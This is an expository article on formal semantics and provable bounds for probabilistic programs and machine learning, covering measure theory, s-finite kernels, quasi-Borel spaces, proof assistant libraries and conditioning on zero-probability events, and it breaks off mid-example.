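# Formal semantics and provable bounds for probabilistic programs and machine learning

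## What formal semantics and provable bounds are

A formal semantics assigns every program or model an exact mathematical object as its meaning. For a program that uses random numbers, the object is usually a probability distribution over its possible outputs. A claim about the program's behaviour then becomes a mathematical statement that people can prove and a computer can check. Researchers have done this for probabilistic programs, for algorithms that draw inferences from data, for the theory of learning from samples and for neural networks. The practical aim is a behavioural bound, a proved limit on what a program or model does, such as a range its output never leaves or a maximum probability of failure.

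### Running, testing and stating a meaning

A two-line program draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then returns 1 if u is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

A single run of the program outputs 1 or 0, which is almost no evidence of how likely each output is. Testing the program means running it many times and counting the 1s. Over 1,000 runs, the share of 1s has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so a test of that size cannot reliably distinguish this program from one whose threshold is 0.31. More runs reduce the uncertainty but never remove it. The program's meaning can be derived without running it. The draws that lead to the output 1 fill the interval from 0 to 0.3, which has length 0.3, so the program denotes the distribution that gives 1 probability 0.3 and 0 probability 0.7.

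The calculation assumes that the generator delivers uniform draws. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen note in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (2020) that practical generators are often pseudo-random and only approximate true randomness.

For two lines of code this is arithmetic, but the same paper gives short programs for which it is not. One of them moves a point at random on an infinite two-dimensional grid, one step at a time, until the point returns to its start. This program halts with probability 1, but the three-dimensional version has a positive probability of never halting. Testing could not establish the difference, because any test has to stop at some point, and some runs of both versions will still be unfinished then.

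Another of their programs estimates π. It picks a billion random points in a unit square, finds the fraction that fall inside a quarter circle, and multiplies it by four. The program obviously halts, so the important question is how likely its answer is to be close to π. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to fall far from its average, shows that the probability of an error above 0.001 is at most 0.27%. Dahlqvist and colleagues observe that questions about probabilistic programs tend to have numerical answers, unlike the mostly yes-or-no questions about ordinary programs.

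### The probability behind the bounds

A measure generalises length, area and volume. It assigns sizes to sets so that the size of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes, even for an infinite sequence of sets. A probability measure, also called a distribution, is a measure with total size 1.

Not every set can have a size. In 1905 Vitali constructed subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 to which no notion of length can apply without contradiction, if sliding a set along the line is to leave its length unchanged. A measure therefore comes with a collection of measurable sets, the ones whose size it gives. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set of outputs, the inputs that lead there also form a measurable set. This condition sounds like a technicality, but without it the phrase "the probability that the program returns 1" might have no value. With it, the distribution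 of the output follows from the distribution μ of the random draw. If f is the function that the program computes from its draw, then for every measurable set B

P(output in B) = μ({u : f(u) is in B}).

If a program also takes an input, its meaning is a Markov kernel, a measurable map from inputs to distributions over outputs. Programs that weight their runs by observed data need s-finite kernels, which are more general.

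The expectation of a random quantity is the average of its values, weighted by their probabilities. For the two-line program, it is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. A sample is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if every item comes from the same distribution and no item carries information about the others. Most theorems about learned models assume i.i.d. data, but data from a changing world often violate this assumption.

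### What a proof checker certifies

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code and checking the proofs by computer. A small part of the software, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each finished derivation. Everything else can be large and unreliable, because the proof checker will reject wrong derivations from automated search or an AI model, however many there are. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) calls this arrangement by its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. A library is a reusable collection of definitions and checked theorems, which can grow to hundreds of thousands of theorems without making the proof checker bigger.

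Most formalised work on probability and learning uses one of three proof assistants, Lean, Rocq or Isabelle/HOL. Lean is also a programming language, and its community library, Mathlib, covers measure theory and probability. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) describes the library's treatment of conditional distributions. Rocq, formerly Coq, has the MathComp-Analysis library for real analysis and measure theory, and its users have formalised Markov and s-finite kernels to help define the meaning of probabilistic programs. In Isabelle/HOL, a theorem is a value that only the rules of inference can produce. *50 years of proof assistants* traces this design to the Edinburgh LCF system of the 1970s. Isabelle/HOL's libraries include quasi-Borel spaces, a replacement for measurable spaces that allows functions to be random values.

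Coretto (2026) stresses in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that a proof checker certifies only that the conclusion follows if the hypotheses hold of the objects in the statement. Coretto's example is the dominated convergence theorem, which lets a mathematician exchange a limit and an integral. In a printed proof, the words "by dominated convergence" are enough. In Lean, the user has to supply a single integrable function g and prove that each function in the sequence is measurable, that g bounds the whole sequence, and that the sequence converges. The bound and the convergence may fail on a set of measure zero. Any condition the user cannot prove has to appear as a hypothesis of the new theorem, where readers can see it.

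In another of Coretto's cases, a theorem is named for the maximum likelihood estimator of the normal distribution. It establishes that two familiar formulas, for the mean and the variance, converge to the true values as the sample grows, provided the data are identically distributed, pairwise independent and of finite variance. The checked statement does not assume that the data are normal, and it does not include the classical result that these formulas maximise the likelihood for normal data. Someone who read only the theorem's name would therefore think the proof checker had verified more than it had. If the data drift over time, the theorem remains correct but does not apply.

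A proof checker also accepts theorems that are useless because their hypotheses can never hold. In a minimal example from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the hypotheses are that an integer x is both below 0 and above 0, so every property of x follows.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested these limits on a small scale by introducing deliberate errors into formal models of games and theorems about them. The Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid certificates. A certificate is data from an untrusted program that lets a trusted checker confirm a claim. A separate audit, not the proof checker, flagged all six theorems that held only because their premises were impossible or their set of starting states was empty. Errors in the models' own rules went undetected, as expected, because the proof checker does not test whether a model matches the game. Likewise, only a reader can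 judge whether the specification, the exact statement of the property to be proved, expresses what its author intended.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that has not been proved correct but must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the two-line program, it includes the random number generator. For a theorem in Lean, it includes the logic, the proof checker's own code and the reader's interpretation of the theorem's statement.

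A command in Lean lists the axioms on which a theorem depends. For ordinary mathematics there are three: equivalent statements are equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating related elements as equal. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes these as standard and benign. An unfinished proof appears in the list as an extra axiom, and so does anything else that a library's writers assumed. StatLean, one of the newer statistics libraries, had 44 axioms by Coretto's account, most of them standard results that it takes without proof.

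The proof checker can have bugs. The worst bugs allow a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition and from which every other statement follows. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), release notes from July, describes such a bug, which a malicious program could use to get any theorem accepted. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed three more ways to prove False, two in the proof checker and one in the software that runs it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three using the company's internal models. Each requires deliberately constructed input, so the danger lies in proofs from untrusted sources, which include unreviewed AI proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference.

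The main defence is to run several independently written proof checkers on the same proof, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this in November 2026 when they certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The communities also certified the statement, which is a separate job from certifying the proof.

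Heavy computation can enlarge the trusted base again. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of a compiled program, which is much faster than having the proof checker evaluate every step, but the compiler and its libraries must then be correct too. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) shows a case where a compiled library left over from an earlier version of a definition led Lean to accept a proof of False. This shortcut is tempting for bounds on neural networks because they involve a lot of arithmetic.

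Still, for most claims about statistics and learned models, bugs in a proof checker seem less worrying than hypotheses that fail in practice. An honest user is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a hypothesis can fail without an adversary.

### Four kinds of bound

Provable claims about programs and models come in four kinds, which differ in what they range over.

| Kind of bound | What it ranges over | Example |
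|---|---|---|
| Equality of two distributions | Every measurable set of outputs | A fast sampler and a slow reference sampler give each set of outputs the same probability. |
| Property of every input in a set | All inputs in the set, with no exceptions | The network gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from this photograph's by at most 1%. |
| High probability over a sample | The random draw of training or test data | With probability at least 95% over the draw of 1,000 i.i.d. test examples, the model's true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the observed rate. |
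| Probability over the model's own output | The model's random choices, for a given input | For this prompt, the model writes a forbidden string with probability at most one in a million. |

The 3.9-point figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, and it holds only if nobody chose or adjusted the model after seeing the test examples. The error rate and the 95% are different probabilities. The error rate is the probability that the model gets a new example wrong, while the 95% describes how often the procedure yields a true bound across random draws of the test examples. Once the 1,000 examples are fixed, the bound is either true or false.

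None of the four implies another. Equality of distributions relates two programs but does not establish that their shared behaviour is good. A sampler that reproduces a distribution exactly also reproduces its bad outputs at the original rate. Programs with equal distributions can still disagree on a given run. For example, changing the two-line program to return 1 when u is above 0.7 leaves its distribution the same, but the old and new versions never return 1 on the same draw.

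A model can satisfy a guarantee for every input in a region and still be useless. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is stable under small changes to the pixels, but it misclassifies every picture of a dog. Conversely, a model with a true error rate of 4% can fail on every input in some region, provided that the region has a probability of at most 4% under the data distribution, and an attacker would look for such a region.

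An average failure rate over inputs can also hide a high rate on particular inputs. Suppose a language model gives a harmful reply half the time to one prompt in every 1,000, and never otherwise. Its failure rate over random prompts is 0.05%, so a test on a random sample could correctly support a low bound, but the rate is 50% for a user who types one of those prompts. A bound on the model's output for one prompt leaves all other prompts unconstrained. It also does not rule out failure on the prompt it covers. If the probability of failure is one in a million per reply, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent replies is about 63%.

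Proofs often need to combine these kinds of results. If two programs have equal output distributions, any bound on the output probabilities of one also holds for the other, so one can analyse a simple program and apply the result to a complicated one. This is valid because the equality is a proved theorem, and the final bound also requires that theorem's hypotheses.

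## What a probabilistic program means

Proving that two programs have the same output distribution requires a rule that assigns a distribution to every program. The rule should be compositional, so that the meaning of a program depends only on the meanings of its parts. A proof about one part then stays valid inside a larger program.

### A small language and a bus timetable

Staton, in *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, gives such a rule for a small language. Ordinary calculations, such as additions and comparisons, denote measurable functions. Six constructs combine them into programs:

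- return(e) gives back the value of e.
- sample(d) draws a value from the distribution d.
- score(w) multiplies the weight of the current run by w. Every run starts with weight 1.
- let x = t in u runs t, names its result x, and then runs u.
- if b then t else u runs one of two branches.
- normalize(t) turns the weighted results of t into a probability distribution, the posterior.

The number passed to score is usually a likelihood, meaning the probability or probability density of the observed data given the values the run has drawn so far.

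In Staton's example, someone has forgotten what day it is and sees four buses pass in an hour. Ten buses an hour run on weekdays and three an hour at the weekend. How likely is it to be the weekend? Suppose that all seven days are equally likely beforehand and that buses arrive independently at an average rate of r an hour. The Poisson formula then gives four buses in an hour the probability r⁴e⁻ʳ/24, and the program is:

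```
normalize(
  let weekend = sample(bernoulli(2/7)) in
  let r = (if weekend then 3 else 10) in
  let _ = score(r^4 * exp(-r) / 24) in
  return(weekend))
```

Here bernoulli(2/7) is the distribution that gives "true" probability 2/7. There are only two cases to work out.

| Day | Prior | Weight from score | Prior × weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 2/7 | 0.168 | 0.0480 | 0.78 |
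| Weekday | 5/7 | 0.0189 | 0.0135 | 0.22 |

The last step divides each product by their sum, 0.0615, which is the probability that the model gives to seeing four buses at all. (Staton's chapter prints the two posterior values against the wrong days, but its products are right.)

A simulation without weights gives the same answer. It draws a number of buses in each run and discards the run unless the number is four. About 78% of the runs it keeps are weekends, but it discards 94% of all runs, which is one reason to use weights.

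The 0.78 follows exactly from the model. Real buses tend to bunch, and when they do, the Poisson formula and the 0.78 are both wrong, although the program's meaning doesn't change.

### Programs without score

Without score, every run keeps weight 1, and a program fragment denotes a Markov kernel whose inputs are the values of the variables that the fragment uses but does not define.

A kernel k from a space X to a space Y assigns each input x in X a measure on Y. The measure of a set B is written k(x, B), and for every measurable B it must be a measurable function of x. The kernel is a Markov kernel if k(x, Y) = 1 for every x, which means that it assigns each input a probability distribution.

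The meaning of return(e) puts all the probability on the single value e(x). The meaning of sample(d) is d itself, which may have parameters that depend on x. A branch has the meaning of whichever alternative x selects. Most of the work is in sequencing. If t denotes the kernel k and u denotes the kernel l, then let y = t in u denotes the kernel m with

m(x, C) = ∫ l(x, y, C) k(x, dy).

The integral is the probability that u ends in C after t returns y, averaged over y with the distribution that t gives it. It is defined only if l(x, y, C) is measurable in y, which is why the definition of a kernel includes the measurability condition.

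The integral is a sum when there are finitely many results. Degenne has a toy example in which good weather follows a good day with probability 0.8 and a bad day with probability 0.4. Composing this kernel with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead. The probability of good weather two days after a good day is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

If k and l are Markov kernels, then l(x, y, –) has total size 1 for every y. Its average over y also has total size 1, so m is a Markov kernel. By induction on program structure, every program without score denotes a Markov kernel.

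### What score changes

The instruction score(w) returns no information, so its result space has a single point. score(w) denotes the measure that gives this point the size |w|. Staton takes the absolute value because a measure cannot be negative. The rule for let is unchanged. Before the final normalize, the bus program therefore denotes the measure that gives "true" the size 0.0480 and "false" the size 0.0135. This measure is unnormalised, meaning that its total need not be 1.

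It would be simpler if the total could at least never exceed 1, but likelihoods rule this out. Suppose that the person measures a gap of 15 minutes between two buses instead of counting them. An exact gap has probability zero, so the program scores with a probability density, re^(−r/4), which is 1.42 at the weekend and 0.82 on a weekday. A language that accepted only weights up to 1 would exclude this model. (The posterior probability of a weekend comes to 0.41.)

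Another design, which Staton used in earlier work with colleagues, keeps probability distributions but defines them over pairs of a weight and a result. This design distinguishes some programs that should be treated as equivalent. For example, suppose one program tosses a fair coin, scores 4 for heads and 6 for tails, and returns 42 either way, while another scores 5 and returns 42. The two are equal as unnormalised measures, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, but they differ as distributions over pairs.

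Unnormalised measures can also be infinite, even in a program of three harmless-looking lines:

```
let x = sample(exponential(1)) in
let _ = score(exp(x)) in
return(x)
```

The exponential distribution has density e⁻ˣ on the positive numbers, and the score multiplies it by eˣ, so the product is 1 at every positive x. An interval from a to b therefore gets the size b − a, its ordinary length, and the whole half-line gets infinite size.

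There is no posterior in this case, because a measure with an infinite total cannot be normalized to have total 1. Staton illustrates this with an astronomer whose telescope becomes more precise the longer it runs. The total is infinite only if the measured distance exactly matches the true one, so such data almost never occur for a complete statistical model. Fragments of sensible programs, however, can have infinite measures. If the three lines above also score x by some density f, the whole program has total 1 and denotes the distribution with density f. Programmers use this technique to sample from one distribution by way of another, so a semantics that banned infinite measures would exclude working programs.

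So normalize has three possible outcomes: a posterior together with the total it divided by, a report that the total was zero, or a report that the total was infinite. A total of zero means that the data are impossible under the model, as with an observation of −42 buses.

No algorithm can always determine which outcome will occur. Staton proves this by constructing, for any computer program M, a probabilistic program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, then scores 1 if M halts after exactly as many steps as there were tosses, and 0 otherwise. The total is above zero exactly when M halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The semantics therefore defines the posterior of every program that has one, but does not provide a way to compute it.

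### Why s-finite kernels

If the semantics allowed every kernel, the integral in the rule for let might not be well defined. The semantics therefore needs a class of kernels that includes score and is closed under sequencing.

A kernel k is finite if a single number bounds k(x, Y) for all inputs x. Markov kernels are finite, with bound 1. The kernel of score(w), with w as its input, is not finite, because w can be arbitrarily large, but it is a countable sum of finite kernels. For each whole number i ≥ 0, let kᵢ equal this kernel when i ≤ |w| < i + 1 and zero otherwise. Each kᵢ is finite, with bound i + 1, and together they sum to the kernel of score(w). A kernel is called s-finite if it is a countable sum of finite kernels.

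Textbooks on measure theory mostly use a narrower class, the σ-finite measures. These are also countable sums of finite measures, but the pieces must sit on regions that do not overlap. Vákár and Ong (2018), in *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels*, point out that composing σ-finite kernels can produce a measure that is not σ-finite. The three-line program above has a σ-finite measure, because the half-line can be cut into intervals of length 1. If its last line is changed to discard x and return a fixed value, all the infinite mass lands on one point, which cannot be divided, so the measure is no longer σ-finite. It is still s-finite, because it is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … of unit masses at that point.

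Staton proved in 2017 that s-finite kernels are closed under composition, extending a classical result for finite kernels. Two s-finite kernels k and l are each a countable sum of finite kernels. The integral of a countable sum of non-negative terms is the sum of their integrals, so the composite of k and l is the sum of the composites of all pairs of pieces. Each of these is a finite kernel, bounded by the product of the two pieces' bounds, and there are countably many pairs, so the composite of k and l is s-finite.

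The counting measure on the real numbers lies outside this class. It assigns each set its number of elements, so each single number has size 1. If programs could draw from it, some would have no meaning. For example, some measurable sets in the plane have a projection onto the horizontal axis that is not measurable, and a short program using the counting measure would test whether its input lies in such a projection.

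The small language cannot express the counting measure on the real numbers, because it can express only s-finite measures, which are countable sums of finite measures. In a measure of finite total size T, fewer than nT points can have a size above 1/n. Since this holds for every positive whole number n, only countably many points have positive size. The same is true of a countable sum of such measures. The counting measure gives every real number positive size, so it is not s-finite.

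### Swapping the order of statements

If two statements do not use each other's results, a programmer expects to be able to swap them. A compiler might do so for speed, and an inference algorithm might move a score forward to find hopeless runs sooner. In the semantics, the swap is the equation

∫∫ g(x, y) ν(dy) μ(dx) = ∫∫ g(x, y) μ(dx) ν(dy),

where μ and ν are the meanings of the two statements and g is the meaning of the rest of the program. Fubini's theorem establishes this for σ-finite measures, and it remains true for s-finite ones.

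Swapping the order of two draws can change the result when one of them is from the counting measure. Suppose a program draws r uniformly between 0 and 1 and s from the counting measure. If it draws r first, exactly one value of s matches, so the outcome r = s has weight 1. If it draws s first, r equals s with probability 0, so the same outcome has weight 0.

Vákár and Ong call the s-finite version of Fubini's theorem "limited" because two s-finite measures, unlike two σ-finite ones, can have several product measures, meaning measures on pairs that give each rectangle the product of its sides' measures. The two orders of integration still agree, which is all the semantics needs, but anyone who proves theorems about s-finite measures has to specify which product they mean. The Isabelle/HOL library for measure theory defines the product by integrating twice, so Hirata, Minamide and Sato (2023),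 in *Semantic Foundations of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs in Isabelle/HOL*, could follow the σ-finite proof almost unchanged.

### Functions as random values

In languages such as Church and Anglican, programs can return functions as well as numbers and truth values, and can also take functions as input. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Bayesian linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data. The program draws a slope s and an intercept b, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. It forms the function f(x) = sx + b, scores it against the five data points (1, 2.5), (2, 3.8), (3, 4.5), (4, 6.2) and (5, 8.0), with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and then returns f.

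The posterior is a distribution over functions. By the usual formulas for normal distributions, its average line has slope about 1.34 and intercept about 0.96. Applying the random function to 6 should give a random number with a mean of about 9.0.

For straight lines, returning the pair (s, b) avoids the issue, but a general language must handle functions that no fixed list of numbers describes. In 1961 Robert Aumann proved that no choice of measurable sets on the collection of measurable functions from reals to reals makes application, the map from (f, x) to f(x), measurable. Without measurability, measure theory has no general rule for assigning a distribution to the result of "draw f, then apply it to 6".

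The obstacle is the complexity of the Borel sets, the measurable sets of real numbers used here. They are built from intervals by taking complements and countable unions, and they form levels of increasing complexity with no highest level. For any measurable set of pairs (f, x), all the slices at a fixed f lie at or below some level. The set of pairs with f(x) = 1 has no such limit, so it is not measurable. Every Borel set is one of its slices, because f can be the function that is 1 on that Borel set and 0 elsewhere.

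### Quasi-Borel spaces

Heunen and colleagues get around Aumann's theorem by changing what a space consists of. A measurable space is a set together with its measurable subsets. A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with a collection of functions from the real numbers to X, its permitted random elements. The idea is that a random real number r serves as the seed, and a random element α turns the seed into a value α(r) in X. The collection has to meet three closure conditions:

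1. If α is a random element and g is a measurable function from reals to reals, then r ↦ α(g(r)) is a random element. One may process the seed first.
2. Every constant function is a random element.
3. If countably many non-overlapping Borel sets cover the real line, and each has its own random element, then the function that follows the local random element on each set is also a random element. One may choose between random elements by looking at the seed.

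Morphisms take the place of measurable functions. A morphism from X to Y is a function h such that, for every random element α of X, the function r ↦ h(α(r)) is a random element of Y.

The morphisms from X to Y now form a space of their own. A map φ that sends each seed r to a morphism φ(r) is a random element of this space if the two-argument map (r, x) ↦ φ(r)(x) is a morphism. Application is then a morphism too, because it sends random elements to random elements. A random element of the space of pairs (function, input) consists of a random function φ and a random input β that share the seed r. Application turns it into r ↦ φ(r)(β(r)). This feeds the pair (r, β(r)) to the two-argument map, which is a morphism by assumption, so the result is a random element of Y.

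A probability distribution on a quasi-Borel space is a pair (α, μ) of a random element and an ordinary distribution μ on the reals. To draw from it, draw r from μ and return α(r). In the terms of measure theory, α pushes μ forward to X. Expectations reduce to integrals over the reals as well:

E[h] = ∫ h(α(r)) μ(dr).

Two pairs count as the same distribution if they give every such h the same expectation, just as two programs can produce the same distribution in different ways.

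The regression program needs two independent draws, and a single seed can supply both because a real number has infinitely many digits. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, its digits in odd positions form one uniform number, and its digits in even positions form another, independent of the first. Standard transformations turn these into the slope s(r) and the intercept b(r), and α(r) is the line with that slope and intercept.

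The new spaces also preserve ordinary probability theory. The morphisms between standard Borel spaces are exactly the measurable functions, and standard Borel spaces include the reals, finite lists of reals and nearly every other space used in applied statistics. A theorem about a program that handles only numbers therefore means the same thing in both settings.

For programs that also use score, μ has to be an s-finite measure instead of a probability distribution. These measures, together with operations for return and let, form the s-finite measure monad. Being a monad means that the operations obey the expected laws, for example that regrouping a sequence of lets does not change its meaning. This monad is also commutative, which means that swapping independent statements is valid too.

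### What the libraries contain

*Semantics of Probabilistic Programs using S-Finite Kernels in Coq* (Affeldt, Cohen and Saito, 2023) adds s-finite kernels to the MathComp-Analysis library in Rocq, so that users can prove that a transformation preserves a program's meaning. *An overview of MathComp-Analysis and its applications* (Affeldt, 2025) reports that the whole library has about 90,000 lines. The library's classical reasoning rests on three axioms much like Lean's.

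*Experimenting with an Intrinsically-Typed Probabilistic Programming Language in Coq* (2023) adds a formal syntax for programs with sampling, scoring and normalisation, in which ill-typed programs cannot be written. Because the syntax represents programs as data, one can state theorems about all programs of the language, such as the correctness of a compiler. *A Formal Foundation for Equational Reasoning on Probabilistic Programs* (2025) supplies standard distributions and uses them to check the main examples of a 2018 tutorial by Chung-chieh Shan, which proves programs equal by rewriting one into the other step by step. The language in this line of work has no function values.

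Isabelle/HOL has the fullest treatment of functions. According to *Formalized Foundations for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Hirata, 2025), the Isabelle/HOL formalisation of quasi-Borel spaces, published in 2022, was the first in any proof assistant. The s-finite measure monad followed in 2023. People had been relying on this monad's laws, but Hirata and colleagues could find no detailed proof of them in the literature, and the monad's definition varied from paper to paper. They had to work out the proofs before formalising them.

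In their library, a program is an Isabelle term, and an automatic prover checks that it is a morphism, much as a compiler checks types. Partly for this reason, a proof about Monte Carlo estimation takes about 140 lines, down from about 450 in their earlier work. The drawback is that programs are not data, so the library has no built-in way to reason about all of them at once.

One of their verified programs learns the mean of a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ from a list of n numbers. If the prior for the mean is normal with mean δ and standard deviation ξ, they prove that the posterior is normal with

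mean = (ξ² × sum of the data + σ²δ) / (nξ² + σ²), and variance = ξ²σ² / (nξ² + σ²).

With σ = 1, ξ = 3 and ten numbers that average 2, a prior centred on 0 gives a posterior mean of 1.98, and a prior centred on 10 gives 2.09. Both posteriors have a standard deviation of 0.31. Hirata and colleagues also prove that, for any two normal priors, the posteriors become arbitrarily close once the list is long enough, provided that the average of the data stays within a fixed bound.

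The theorem holds for any list of numbers. It does not require the data to come from a normal distribution, or from any distribution, so it does not guarantee that the posterior is near a true mean. Given a long list of readings from a miscalibrated instrument, the theorem implies that the posterior would concentrate tightly around a wrong value.

Mathlib treats kernels as part of probability theory. Degenne's development, about 10,000 lines, covers Markov, finite and s-finite kernels and several ways of composing them. It leaves out σ-finite kernels, mainly because they do not compose well. It also defines the posterior as a kernel from data to distributions, using a theorem about splitting joint distributions. It does not include a programming language, so a user who wants to reason about programs has to supply the syntax and semantics.

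*Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4* (Vandikas and Sotoudeh, 2026) builds on Mathlib to add function spaces. The development has over 8,000 lines and also covers lists, finite sets and quotients. Heunen and colleagues had said that one proof follows by expanding the definitions, but Vandikas and Sotoudeh could not make that work and followed the longer Isabelle proof instead. Their distributions are probability distributions only, so score has no meaning there yet. They also have not formalised Bayesian linear regression, which the Isabelle development includes.

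General recursion was also still missing. A recursive program may call itself with no guarantee of stopping, and its meaning is the limit of what it does with at most 1, 2, 3, … calls. For example, a program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads stops within n tosses with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the limit is 1. Taking such limits in general requires a space with an order in which increasing sequences have limits, and the limit of an increasing sequence of permitted random elements must also be a permitted random element. The Lean library's page on *Omega quasi-borel spaces* defines spaces of this kind. Vandikas and Sotoudeh had formalised products and functions for them, but not the space of distributions, which is needed to give meaning to recursive programs that make random choices.

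Rocq also acquired a library for quasi-Borel spaces in 2026, Baudart's *Quasi-Borel Spaces in Rocq*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 alongside the human author. The library includes Bayesian linear regression. According to LLM4Rocq, the site that hosts the library, one chapter connects its distributions to the s-finite kernels of MathComp-Analysis. *Library Before Proof* (2026), which uses the library as a case study, reports that the library has no unfinished proofs and no axioms of its own. People still have to judge the definitions, and the paper treats readability for mathematicians as the harder problem.

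| Library | Proof assistant | Measures | Functions as random values | Main limit for program semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affeldt and colleagues, with later extensions | Rocq | s-finite | No | No function values |
| Baudart | Rocq | Probability | Yes | Its monad does not cover unnormalised measures |
| Hirata and colleagues | Isabelle/HOL | s-finite | Yes | No general recursion |
| Degenne (Mathlib) | Lean | s-finite | No | No programming language |
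| Vandikas and Sotoudeh | Lean | Probability | Yes | No score and no general recursion |

Readers of theorems from these libraries should also know what an operation returns when it has no sensible result. Staton's normalize reports a failure if the total is zero or infinite. The Isabelle version returns the null measure, which gives every set the size 0. Mathlib similarly sets certain products of kernels to zero unless both kernels are s-finite. Such default values are standard practice because they keep side conditions out of every formula, but the theorems then have to state those conditions.

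Another of Staton's examples, which Hirata and colleagues verified, shows where. A person who has lost track of time sees two bicycles pass a minute apart and wants to infer the hour. The program takes as input a function f that gives the number of bicycles per hour at each time of day. For every measurable f without negative values, the theorem gives the posterior probability that the time lies in a set U as

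∫_U f(t) e^(−f(t)/60) dt / N,

where N is the same integral over all 24 hours. It assumes that N is neither zero nor infinite. N cannot be infinite here, because the integrand never exceeds 60/e, about 22. But N is zero if f is zero all day, and in that case the program returns the null measure.

The null measure assigns every event probability 0, so a statement such as "the probability of failure is at most one in a million" would be true, and a proof checker would accept it, even for a program that has no posterior. A bound on a posterior therefore needs a second theorem showing that the total mass before normalization is positive and finite.

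## Conditioning on observed data

Programs take account of data by conditioning on it. If the observed event E has positive probability, the definition of conditional probability, which underlies Bayes' rule, covers the case:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Seeing four buses in an hour has positive probability, so the formula P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) applies. A gap of exactly 15 minutes between two buses has probability zero, like every exact value of a continuous quantity. P(A and E) is then also zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

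The bus program avoided this problem by scoring with a probability density, which is called soft conditioning. The two main alternatives are neighbourhood limits, which replace E with events of positive probability that shrink towards it, and disintegration, which conditions on the value of a fixed observed quantity. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) compares all three. A good test is its example of a program that draws X from the standard normal distribution and observes that X² equals 4. X must be 2 or −2, and the normal distribution is symmetric, so each value should have probability one half.

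### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

An event of probability zero may have no single correct conditional distribution, so the difficulty is not only in calculating one. For example, suppose a point is picked uniformly on a globe. If someone measures its latitude and finds 0, the longitude is still uniform, so the point is uniform along the equator. A circle through the poles is just the equator rotated, but if someone instead learns that the point lies on a particular circle of this kind, the latitude keeps its original distribution. That distribution puts half the probability within 30 degrees of the equator, whereas a uniform point on the circle would be there only a third of the time.

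This happens because the approximations have different shapes. A thin band around the equator has the same width all the way round, but a thin wedge between two meridians is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles.

Even a single set can have two conditional distributions, depending on how it is described. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) uses the line on which two random numbers are equal, which can be described as either X₁ − X₂ = 0 or X₁/X₂ = 1. If both numbers are independent standard normals, the average absolute value of X₁ is 0.56 conditional on X₁ − X₂ = 0 and 0.89 conditional on X₁/X₂ = 1. A ratio within ε of 1 allows a larger difference when the numbers are larger, so conditioning on the ratio gives more weight to points far from zero.

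Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero is inadmissible. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Borel wanted the measurement described realistically enough to show events of positive probability. *The lion in the attic* (Bungert and Wacker, 2020) proposes a standard choice based on Hausdorff measure, which extends length and area to curved sets. But re-expressing data on, say, a logarithmic scale changes lengths, and Saad maintains that no choice is canonical. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) points out that the paradox does not arise if one specifies which random variable was observed.

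### Soft conditioning

In soft conditioning, the instruction "observe z from D" is shorthand for a score with the density of D at z, or with the probability of z if D is discrete. The widely used languages Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC work this way.

The method works best when every run observes the same quantities, as in the bus program. The probability that a gap falls in a short interval of width w around 15 minutes is about w times the density at 15 minutes. The factor w is the same for every run and cancels in the normalisation, so the density alone is enough.

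This method fails on the test example. X² has no density once X is known, so the user has to observe that the statement "X² = 4" is true. A run then has weight 1 if its draw is exactly 2 or −2, and weight 0 otherwise. Almost every run has weight 0, so the total weight is 0 and there is no posterior. Some systems return draws from the prior with zero weights and give no warning.

Saad also tries the textbook method of using probabilities for discrete quantities and densities for continuous ones. The density of X at 2 is 0.054 and the density of X² at 4 is 0.027, so dividing the first by the second gives a "probability" of 2 that X is 2 given that X² is 4. The value −2 also gets a "probability" of 2, so the two sum to 4 instead of 1. A common workaround is to assume that the observation has a little noise, for example with standard deviation 0.001. This gives nearly the right answer here, but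 it changes the model, and only about one run in 6,000 comes close enough to the observation to get an appreciable weight.

An observation inside only one branch causes a different failure. The following program is from Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, adapted to the notation used here. It draws a person's height in metres, then tosses a coin to decide whether to take a measurement:

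```
normalize(
  let h = sample(normal(1.7, 0.5)) in
  let measured = sample(bernoulli(1/2)) in
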